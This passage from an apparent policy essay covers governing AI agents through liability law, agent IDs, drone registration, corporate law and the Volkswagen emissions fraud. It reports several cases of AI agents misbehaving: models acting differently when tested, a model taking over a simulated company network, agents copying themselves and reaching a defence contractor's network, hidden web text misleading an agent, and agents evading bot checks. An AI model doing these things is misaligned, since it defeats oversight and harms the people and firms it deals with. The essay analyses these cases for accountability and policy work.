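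The soup case is a better test of Ning and Ding's argument, and the Directive handles it fairly well. Under the Directive, a manufacturer's control depends largely on whether it can still update the software, which it can do without being able to predict what the software will do. If the software firm runs the agent on its own servers, it has that control however much the agent has learned. The firm also owes the resident no less if someone else contributed to the harm. If a hidden line on a supplier's website misled a defective agent, the resident could claim the full amount from the firm, which could then pursue the supplier. Ning and Ding recommend stricter product liability for systems with few social ties, which seem to include this agent, but they doubt that such liability is enough for agents that negotiate contracts.

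Their criticism applies more strongly to preventing harm. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which several companies each know only part of what an agent might do. The AI developer has never seen the care company's allergy records, and the care company can't examine the model. A third company may supply the tool that connects the agent to those records, and toolmakers generally fall outside the Act's main categories. A court can order these companies to produce their evidence after an accident, but perhaps nobody will have combined it before then.

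The chain would be shorter if the care company built its own agent from free and open-source software. The Directive exempts such software when it is supplied outside commercial activity, so the resident might have no claim against its developers. But a company that develops a product for its own use can count as the manufacturer, so the resident could still sue the care company.

All of these claims depend on finding a company to sue. If an agent running under a false name orders 3,000 boxes of gloves, the supplier that ships them may have a valid claim but no one to bring it against.

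## Vehicle registration as a model for identifying agents

A supplier that can't find out who sent an AI agent to order 3,000 boxes of gloves has much the same problem as a cyclist who can't identify a hit-and-run driver. Britain has required cars to carry number plates since 1904, and a witness who remembers one can lead the police to a name. People who want something similar for AI agents tend to talk about the plate, but it would achieve little without a system for tracing it to a name.

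Manufacturers also stamp a permanent 17-character number on the body of a modern car. A thief can change the plates in minutes but will struggle to remove every copy of this number, so police can still tell which car they have found. The plate is for people who can't inspect the car, since a passer-by or a camera can read it while the car is moving.

Neither number identifies a person, so police need the register of keepers to find one. Since the keeper may not have been driving, British law requires keepers to tell the police who was. Those who refuse risk a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points.

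Other parts of the system do more to deter bad driving than to trace bad drivers. Licences let the state test people before they drive and ban them if they drive dangerously. Compulsory insurance compensates the cyclist once police find the driver, and people who crash pay higher premiums. British insurers also pay into a fund for victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, so the cyclist may get compensation even if the search fails. The police can stop any vehicle on the road and seize it if it is uninsured. Without that power, criminals wouldn't bother to register their cars, though careful owners still would.

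### What an agent ID would contain

An agent ID links a running agent to a responsible person or organisation and to information about the system. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving one to each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one session with one user. Two customers can give the same model very different instructions, and an attacker may hijack one session but not the other. A single ID for every copy of ChatGPT would not distinguish between these sessions, just as a single number plate for every Volkswagen Golf would not distinguish between the cars.

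In the simplest version, the ID is a string of characters that identifies the system and the instance. It links to a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The links between agents matter when agents divide up their work. If a fraudster's agent creates 50 others to make scam phone calls, an investigator could use these links to trace any one call back to the first agent.

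The company that runs the model for its customers, here called the host, would issue the ID because it can usually see when a session begins. Anyone who deals with the agent could then check the ID by confirming that nobody altered it on the way, that the named host issued it, and that it belongs to this agent. Ordinary web encryption protects the ID from tampering, and a digital signature proves who issued it. But a stolen ID would still have a valid signature, so the host also has to tie the ID to each message the agent sends. Even then, the person checking has to decide whether to trust the host, and the information in the ID may be wrong.

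None of this gives the investigator the name of a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat this as a separate task called identity binding, and compare it to the way plates and registers link cars to drivers. Someone confirms the person's or company's legal identity and then links it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

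An ID could also carry certificates, much as a car has a record of its roadworthiness tests. An auditor might certify which tools an agent can use, or how closely a person supervises it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the cautionary example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies in the early days of the web, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

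An ID would make a rough equivalent of a police stop possible for agents, because a website that noticed an agent misbehaving could report its ID to the host, which could shut the agent down. Without an ID, the website can block the agent from its own pages but can't stop it from moving to another site.

Motor insurance is harder to copy than registration. Motor insurers set prices partly from a driver's past claims, but an agent that exists for one session has no claims history, so insurers would have to judge the deployer's record or the system's instead. The market is also not moving towards universal cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies.

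### A disputed order

An architecture firm in Bristol uses an agent service hosted by a large AI company to equip its new staff. The agent orders 40 licences for a design program from an online software shop at £120 each, a total of £4,800, payable within 30 days.

Before accepting the order, the shop's website requests an ID. The agent supplies one signed by the AI company. The website checks the signature against the company's public key, a published number that can confirm a signature but can't create one. It also checks that the signature covers this particular order and that the company hasn't cancelled the ID. The ID confirms only that the AI company has verified its customer's legal identity and that the customer has authorised the agent to spend up to £5,000. It doesn't name the architects. The shop emails the licence keys and stores the ID with the invoice.

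Thirty days later nobody has paid, and the email address on the order no longer works because the agent created the mailbox for the task and deleted it afterwards. The shop sends the ID and the time of the order to the AI company, which uses its logs to find the session and the architects' account. The AI company can start by forwarding the invoice, since the architects may never have seen it. If they still don't pay, a court can order the AI company to disclose their name, and the case becomes an ordinary contract dispute.

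Without the ID, the shop would have had only an inactive mailbox and the internet address of a data centre. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) notes that when agents don't identify themselves, retailers find it harder to detect fraud and to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The ID would have mattered less if the shop had sold desks, which need a delivery address, or had taken payment by card, because the bank knows the cardholder. Chan and colleagues similarly concede that police could often trace scam calls through internet providers, so IDs might only save time.

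But saving time could be worth a lot. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods are good enough for any single incident but can't keep up with thousands, because each incident requires several organisations to combine their records. Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 intrusion itself, but the attack traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI. The companies found the link only when their investigations connected.

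### Where agent IDs stand in 2026

Most agents have nothing like a number plate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Only seven published the stable software name and internet addresses that would let a website recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests in the way the software shop would need.

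These figures come from documents, not from tests of the agents, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. Some agents may disclose more than the index shows, but a shop can hardly base its checks on an undocumented practice.

The main US effort is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the standards agency NIST launched on 17 February 2026. IDMWORKS, an identity consultancy, lists the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on how agents prove who they are. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from the same month, raises basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last beyond a single task, and how to connect it to a human identity.

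The paper proposes adapting existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. But the demonstration project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". This is like starting vehicle registration with warehouse forklifts, which would help the warehouse keep track of them but do nothing for the cyclist. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the project as "planned".

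Industry has moved faster. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and six supported a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other. These protocols make it easier for an agent to log in, but a login for one service doesn't identify the agent to the next. Payment companies have more reason to solve that problem. In autumn 2025, Google announced a protocol that records a customer's permission for a purchase in a signed message, and Visa announced one that helps shops recognise approved agents. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* that bodies that set standards for company identifiers and secure logins are also building ways to verify agents and record human approval.

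No government keeps a general register of running agents. *AI Identity* (2026) found no US federal law on the subject. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said even US government agencies lacked a unified system for identifying agents. Singapore's cybersecurity agency asks organisations to keep their own registers of trusted agents.

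The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most agents fall outside it. The care company's purchasing agent, for example, would not be listed. The database lists systems, not the individual sessions in which they act, so the software shop couldn't use it to find out who placed the order.

*AICID* (2026) describes a closer match in one small field, a working prototype of a public register for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each record lists the underlying model, its version and a human operator, and a journal could ask for the registration number when someone submits a paper. This might work because authors want to be published. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes a similar bargain for agents in general, which would give legal protections to deployers who register an agent's function, data access and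 level of autonomy.

### Copies, private models and the road

A car remains a single object, whereas agents can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will" (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a person asks an assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents had connected the house to a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision.

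Copying is manageable while a host runs the agents. Whether a customer has one agent or 10,000 makes little difference if the host can trace them all to the same account. Chan and colleagues admit that a user can break the links between related agents by pasting the contents of one session into another, or by spreading the work across several hosts. Each host would still know its own customer, but an investigator would have to contact every host.

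Privately run agents are much harder to identify. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a model whose developer has published its weights, and then there is no host to issue an ID or keep a log. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates that websites use for encryption. But Let's Encrypt only checks that applicants control a web address, so a fraudulent shop can get a certificate as easily as an honest one. An equally convenient service for agents would issue the equivalent of number plates without recording who held them. Checking passports would make the service more useful to investigators, but people running private agents for criminal purposes would avoid it.

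Even a private agent has to use other people's services. Just as a car needs public roads, an agent buying something needs a website, a payment system and a computer to run on. Those services could refuse agents without IDs. Governments could require banks to refuse large payments from such agents, and telephone companies could refuse to connect their calls. Web encryption spread in a similar way. No central authority enforced it, but most sites adopted it after browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it.

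The vehicle registration model is most convincing for payments, because banks already have to verify their customers and an agent can't spend money that a bank refuses to transfer. It is less convincing for computing. Cloud companies know who rents their computers but usually not what those customers run, and smaller models can run on a home computer.

Websites make the weakest checkpoints because they often can't tell an agent from a person. If a shop demands IDs only from agents, it gives them a reason to pose as people. The developer of Browser Use, an agent in the index, advertises that it can get past systems designed to block bots and browse "like a human". Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that such assistants work just like human ones. Posing as a person does little harm to accountability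 if the agent logs in to its owner's account, because the other party can still trace a dispute to the owner. It does more harm on sites that let anyone open an account under an invented name.

The comparison with roads fails for agents that break into computer systems. Even a stolen car has to use the road, where a camera may read its plate, but an agent that enters a company's network through a software flaw never reaches a checkpoint where it has to show an ID. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents is less mature than other agent infrastructure.

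Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace such agents without their cooperation. An investigator plants a distinctive marker, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, so the marker appears in the host's logs. The investigator then asks hosts to search their logs from a short period for the marker, and the host that finds it can identify the account. The method worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to hide the agent.

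A careful criminal could rewrite all incoming text before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. For these cases, the researchers use markers made from the content itself, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone in a phone call. Removing these markers also removes information the agent needs to do its job.

The method still depends on a host that keeps logs and is willing to search them, so it can't trace a model running on the criminal's own computer. The researchers reply that even serious attackers use hosted models because these are the most capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. That is a good argument for building the system now, but it will weaken if models that attackers can run themselves become good enough for the same work.

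### The trial with drones

Drone registration in the United States is the closest real trial of number plates for autonomous machines. Drones are cheap and numerous, and the operator may be out of sight. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners to register any drone heavier than 250 grams, and almost 300,000 did so within 30 days. In May 2017 a court ruled that the FAA had no authority to register hobbyists' drones, but Congress restored the requirement that December.

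People on the ground can't read a registration number on a flying drone, so the FAA added Remote ID, a kind of electronic license plate. The drone broadcasts by radio an identifier, its position, and the position of its operator or take-off point. Operators had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024, partly because equipment was scarce. Enforcement began more than eight years after the first drones were registered.

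It is hard to know how many people comply. The FAA had almost 800,000 registrations in 2024, but one hobbyist's registration can cover any number of drones, and the FAA can't count drones that nobody registered. Remote ID receivers pick up only the drones that are broadcasting. A register of agents would likewise not show how many agents were missing, even if it contained millions of entries.

Compliance is also of little use if nobody reads the signal. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that police agencies knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had no timetable for helping them use it. In January 2025 a drone damaged the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, and the FBI identified the pilot after recovering pieces of the drone, physical evidence of a kind that an AI agent would not leave.

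IDs are easier to add to agents than to older drones. Owners of those drones had to buy and fit a transmitter, but a host can add an ID to every agent session with a software update. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these three companies could give most popular agents an ID fairly quickly. The IDs would help a lot in resolving disputes like the one over the software licences, but very little in tracing people who run their own models to avoid being identified.

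### Tracing and tracking

Anyone near a drone can use Remote ID to see where its operator is standing, although only officials can look up the operator's name. A seller of racing drones challenged this as an unconstitutional search, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022. An agent's ID could reveal much more than a location. If an agent used the same ID at a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer's website and a job board, the three could compare records and learn a lot about the person using it, much as advertisers do with cookies.

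The obvious remedy is to give the agent a different ID at each site and let only the host connect them. That makes it harder for shops to track people across sites, but it also creates one database that criminals would like to steal and governments might demand to see. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that reduced anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. For example, a nurse who uses an agent to send a regulator evidence of neglect at a care home has good reason to fear a system that can trace the evidence back to her.

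IDs can also implicate the wrong person. Criminals copy the number plates of innocent drivers, who then receive the fines. Similarly, someone could steal an agent's ID and use it to commit fraud, and the agent's owner would be suspected. Chan and colleagues therefore think an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. They also worry that companies might use IDs to rank people and unfairly refuse service to some.

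They recommend experimenting on a limited scale, concentrating on agents that make large payments or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but should still admit them. This seems a sensible balance, since an agent that only compares tent prices poses little danger. But any threshold leaves room for fraud beneath it. If banks required IDs only for payments above £1,000, a criminal with 10,000 unidentified agents could still spend £400,000 on stolen cards, with each agent spending £40.

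## Corporations as governed non-human agents

Companies resemble AI agents more closely than cars or drones do. A company isn't a human being, but it pursues goals, chooses how to reach them and can do far more than any one person. Criminals have also long hidden behind shell companies, as they could now hide behind thousands of AI agents. Governments have nonetheless taxed, inspected and punished companies for centuries. If the law can control Volkswagen, which has more than 600,000 employees, it may seem able to control a software agent that orders food.

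Much of that control relies on treating a company as a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so when the care company's purchasing agent orders gloves, the care company owes the money.

### Agents made of people

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a well-organised group can be an agent separate from its members. List extended the idea to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On this account, an agent needs beliefs, goals, and the ability to act on both. For example, a firm that wants more profit and believes that demand is rising will build a factory.

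List takes this literally because economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as pursuing goals. Similarly, people believe in gravity because physicists can't do without it. The argument doesn't apply to every group. A crowd of pedestrians has no goals of its own, and List thinks even a strike is better explained by the goals of the individual strikers.

A company does not always do what its people want, because its position can differ from that of most of its directors. Suppose three directors agree that they should buy an incinerator only if it is safe and the price is fair.

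| | Is it safe? | Is the price fair? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes separately on an incinerator's safety and price, it is committed to a purchase that two of the three directors don't want. If it votes only on the purchase, it turns down an incinerator that one majority considers safe and another considers acceptably priced. The board needs a procedure to keep its decisions consistent, and that procedure helps determine what the company does.

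Some philosophers doubt that this makes the company a separate agent. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people come to act together, and asks whether groups really exist. Courts can fine a company without settling this question.

List describes a company as a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics, and worries that both can leave a "responsibility gap". In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no court held anyone responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible as well as its staff. An AI system might leave a similar gap if it caused harm even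 though its developer, owner and operator had all been careful.

List proposes allowing autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system is fit to be held responsible, or if its legal representatives accept full responsibility for it. A fit system must be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, have the information it needs, and control its own choices. A company can meet the first requirement through bodies such as an ethics committee, but List doesn't think existing AI systems can meet it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality, and that transferring liability fills the gap in responsibility only in some cases. The transfer is still the more practical half of the proposal, and Britain has already chosen a similar approach for self-driving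 cars.

Another possibility is to make the AI system a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to pay for the damage they caused. Critics said manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility. List replies that people who design or authorise an AI system would remain responsible for their part, as company directors do. List also argues that an AI system should have legal rights only where this benefits people or others who matter in themselves.

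The critics still have a point that an agent may not have enough money to pay damages. Suppose the purchasing agent had been a legal person with €20,000 in its account. If the care-home resident with the peanut allergy won €200,000 from the agent alone, she could collect only a tenth of it, so she would be better off suing the software firm.

### The law's tools for companies

A company that disposes of used solvents for factories might pay £400 a tonne to treat them safely, or £50 a tonne to tip them into a disused quarry. If it handles 2,000 tonnes a year, dumping them would save it £700,000 annually.

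The law starts to restrain the company when its founders register it. In the early nineteenth century, a company's charter often limited it to one purpose, such as building a canal. Modern charters usually allow any lawful business, so the main limits on what the solvent company can do are in its environmental permit. The company's directors must act with reasonable care and in its interests, and shareholders can take them to court if they don't. The company must also publish its accounts, and if it is large enough, an outside auditor has to check them. The auditor might ask why a firm that treats 2,000 tonnes of solvent buys so little fuel.

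If the company dumps the solvents anyway, a court can fine it. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it in any year. The fine then has to exceed £7 million before the average penalty outweighs the £700,000 a year the company saves by dumping. But if the whole company is worth only £2 million, a £7 million fine deters it no more than a £2 million one, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. This is an important reason for punishing managers personally, since the threat of prison or a ban on running companies can still deter a director when a larger fine on the company would not.

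In the most serious cases, governments can break up or dissolve a company. A 1911 US Supreme Court ruling split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Governments rarely dissolve large companies because doing so also punishes employees and customers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction over the Enron scandal, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, almost all of its staff had gone.

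Several of these tools have counterparts for AI agents. A deployer can write narrow permissions, as governments once wrote narrow charters, and auditors can read an agent's logs. Shutting down an agent should be easier than dissolving an accounting firm. Fines and prison are harder to adapt, because an agent has no money of its own and no limited lifetime to spend in prison. This hardly matters while a solvent company runs the agent, because a court can punish the company and its directors.

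### AI as a social technology

List regards both companies and some AI systems as agents. The political scientist Henry Farrell and several co-authors think it is a mistake to see either as an agent. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), they compare large models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use what other people know. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter in effect draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. People tend to imagine these models as characters, much as they talk about what "the market" wants.

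Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi develop the idea in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Markets and bureaucracies work by simplifying. A price reduces everything involved in making a loaf of bread to one number, and a census form reduces a person to a few boxes. Language models also simplify, by summarising the patterns in an enormous body of text. Every summary leaves something out, and some people gain from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with bad until the mixture barely qualified for the higher grade, and farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how.

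On this view, it is a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The objection is weaker against claims about what agents do than against claims about their motives, because an agent can choose its own steps towards a goal whether or not it wants anything. GPT-6.2 Astra did so when it took over a simulated company network. Farrell and colleagues accept that future systems could be more like agents, but their 2025 comparison of language models with library catalogues already seems dated for models that can do this.

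Farrell and Shalizi's account is more useful on how societies adapted to earlier social technologies. Print eventually had editors and libel laws, and markets had deposit insurance and financial regulators. People had to fight for these institutions and keep revising them. Farrell and Shalizi also expect people to manipulate any measure that affects their careers. Chinese officials whose promotion depended on economic growth inflated the growth figures, and they would presumably try to mislead a language model that assessed them instead. Volkswagen similarly programmed cars to cheat on laboratory emissions tests.

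### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was about to tighten its limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. They concluded they couldn't meet the new limits with a car that customers would want at the planned cost. So they wrote software that used clues such as the car's speed and steering wheel position to recognise the official test, which is run on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls up during the test and down on the road. The cars passed certification but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in ordinary driving.

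The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Regulators missed the fraud during certification. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on the road in the United States. Researchers drove three cars fitted with measuring equipment. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

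For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that the excess emissions had innocent technical causes. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested some afterwards and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. The company formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made it public on 18 September. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned five days later.

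Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars with false statements. It paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, and had to accept an outside monitor. The company had already agreed to a $15.3 billion settlement to buy back or repair cars, according to ABA Journal's *Volkswagen agrees to pay $4.3B in penalties in emissions scandal*. The penalties and settlement together came to about $33,000 for each affected car in the United States, more than a new diesel Jetta had cost. According to Ara (2025), the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than $33 billion in total.

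Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who had cooperated with prosecutors, received 40 months in August 2017, and Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years that December. Prosecutors had trouble reaching others. Reuters' *Volkswagen agrees to $4.3B emissions cheating settlement* (2017) reports that when a grand jury indicted six executives and employees, five were in Germany. Germany doesn't generally extradite its citizens outside the EU.

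German courts took much longer. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) describes a trial in Braunschweig that lasted almost four years and ended on 26 May 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the heaviest sentence was four years and six months, and that a former head of drive electronics received two years and seven months. The other two defendants received suspended sentences, including one year and three months for Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the most senior of the four. Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing, went on trial separately in September 2024, but the court soon halted the case because of his ill health.

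### What depended on people

The researchers needed no help from inside Volkswagen to run the road test. They could obtain the cars like anyone else, and the software didn't detect the test because nobody had designed it to recognise equipment in the back of a moving car. Outsiders can test many AI agents in a similar way, by giving them ordinary work and checking the results. This is a good reason to test agents in real use as well as before release.

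But the road test showed only that the cars polluted too much. To prove that Volkswagen had cheated, investigators needed someone to explain the software, and people inside the company had reasons to do so. The employee who spoke up in August 2015 apparently acted out of conscience or to stay out of trouble, and Liang could hope for a shorter sentence. If a company's AI agent learns to behave differently in tests, as some models can, there may be no engineer who planned it and no one who can admit to it.

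But human insiders are far from reliable. Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor overruled them and told them not to get caught. The secret then lasted nine years. paNOW's *6 VW employees indicted in emissions scandal; VW fined $4.3B* reports that at least 40 employees allegedly helped destroy evidence. An AI agent can't delete its logs if it has no access to them, so investigators might have better records of an agent's conduct than of a manager's. They could also run a copy of the agent a thousand times to see what it does when a test appears to be over, which no prosecutor can do with a human witness.

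The stronger contrast between corporations and AI agents is in how many people must agree to take part in wrongdoing. The disposal company needs a manager to order the solvents dumped, drivers to take the tankers to the quarry and a bookkeeper to hide the savings. Any of them can refuse, tell a journalist or give evidence in court. An agent that carries out a fraud through software may need no human accomplices. A company that replaces its drivers and bookkeepers with agents also loses people who might have stopped its directors, even if every agent does exactly what it is told.

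Companies also act at human speed. Volkswagen sold the cars for about seven years, and the authorities had time to test them, argue with the company and test them again. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of the simulated network took a little over five hours. A verdict that comes a decade later can still deter a director who expects to face it, but it won't prevent much harm by an agent that finishes within hours. Controls on agents therefore have to work automatically or in advance.

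Companies also can't be copied the way software can. Volkswagen can build another factory, but it has to hire and train thousands of people, who may disagree with head office. A deployer can start 1,000 copies of an agent in minutes, and all of them may have the same fault. The problem is worse when copies spread beyond anyone's control. Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law has traditionally relied on tracing things to their owners, which would be much harder with AI systems that can copy and govern themselves.

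### Companies without people

An agent might gain some of a company's legal powers without any new law on AI. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how someone could put software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of American company whose owners are called members. The founder sets up an LLC, adopts an operating agreement under which it acts as the software decides, transfers the necessary computers and property to it, and then resigns as its only member. The software still isn't a legal person, but it controls one, and through the LLC it can own a building or hire a lawyer.

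Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers the objection that an LLC must have members. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and require 990 of them to approve any change to the software's control of the LLC. If 20 have promised to vote no, at most 980 can vote yes, which is too few for the members to ever take control.

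The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that courts would allow an LLC without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, and Scherer argues that a company that loses all its members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules let an LLC survive for a time after its last member leaves. The technique would need to succeed in only one state, because other states generally defer to the law of the state where a company was formed. In a 2019 post for Oxford Law Blogs, Bayern calls ordinary businesses "a quaint form of artificial intelligence" and argues that courts would struggle to distinguish forbidden autonomous companies from nearly autonomous ones.

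Scherer may be right about how a judge would react to a company with no members. But Bayern's practical point is hard to rebut, because having a single cooperative human owner who never interferes would achieve much the same result. Several US states have also changed their business law to allow businesses run by code (Reyes, 2021).

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that software could control companies and finds this alarming. Such a company would be "harder to catch and impossible to punish", so its greatest advantage over human rivals would be in committing crimes. A founder could instruct it to finance terrorism, harass an opponent or manipulate share prices, and then leave. The company could also set up more companies and put copies of its software in charge. Because it could pay people to open bank accounts and appear in court, outsiders might never learn that no human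 controlled it.

If software ran the solvent company and the company had £2 million in assets, a £7 million fine would still be too large to collect, and there would be no director to send to prison. Bayern agrees that a court could dissolve the company, but by then the software might have moved the money to another one. The software would still need a bank, a computer and someone to drive the tankers. The authorities could put pressure on whoever provided these, but they would first have to find out who that was.

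Running a real business was a serious obstacle for software-controlled companies in 2018, although LoPucki reports that most commentators thought software as sophisticated as the best chess and Go programs could run one profitably. One of Bayern's examples was a network of vending machines, and Claude's early difficulties running a single machine suggest that this was optimistic. But a criminal company might not need to make a profit if its founder gave it enough money. The simplest safeguard would be to require every company to have a human director whom a court can find and punish. Britain already requires every company to have at least one human director, though that director can be a figurehead.

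### When companies shape the rules

Perhaps the most uncomfortable reply to LoPucki comes from Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018), which argues that corporations already show much of the frightening behaviour LoPucki predicts. It also expresses doubt that any government is willing to bring the people in charge of them to justice. Volkswagen's managers are a counterexample, but the complaint has some force because the most senior defendant in Braunschweig avoided prison.

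If companies often escape control, their example is weak support for governing AI agents the same way. Companies can escape through lobbying, through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise, or, as LoPucki describes, by choosing their regulator. A company can register almost anywhere and do business almost everywhere else, so governments that earn money from registrations compete to demand less. In 2005, fees and taxes from registrations provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. LoPucki thinks this competition leads towards no meaningful regulation.

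The history of American ownership rules mostly supports this pessimism. For years Congress failed to pass even a law requiring companies to tell the government which people controlled them, and LoPucki thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Congress did pass it in January 2021, as the Corporate Transparency Act, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The law therefore no longer helped anyone find out who controlled an anonymous Delaware company, or whether any person did.

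Europe's car industry had similar success before and after the Volkswagen scandal. A European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that the European Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2005 that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in laboratory tests. In October 2015, less than six weeks after the scandal broke, EU governments agreed on a road test that would at first let new diesel models emit 2.1 times the legal limit. Carmakers had said they needed time to adapt. The road test was still an improvement on laboratory testing, but the industry had obtained a looser limit when public sympathy for it was lowest.

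Companies that sell AI agents can lobby over the rules that govern them, even if the agents themselves never lobby anyone. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a new group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Companies are entitled to argue about the rules they must follow, and some of their objections will be correct. But governing agents through corporate law depends on governments resisting pressure from the companies that make them.

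Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests partly because they didn't need the industry's permission. They could fit a diesel Jetta with their equipment and drive it. Researchers can likewise buy access to a public AI model and test it, but they can't test a model that a developer uses only internally.

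## Coding agents and the loosening of limits under competition

People decide what an AI agent may do, and they can later loosen its limits. The furniture wholesaler that gives its payments agent £50,000 each morning might double the sum next year, especially if a rival with looser limits pays its suppliers faster. Delegation creep is the gradual removal of limits and human approvals from agents because rivals who remove them gain an advantage. It could defeat ordinary governance even if no agent outwitted anyone, because people would have removed the limits themselves.

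Coding agents are the best place to look for limits loosening under competition because their makers record how people use them. To write and change software, a coding agent reads files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Most commands are harmless, but a wrong one can delete a customer database.

### Supervising agents like staff

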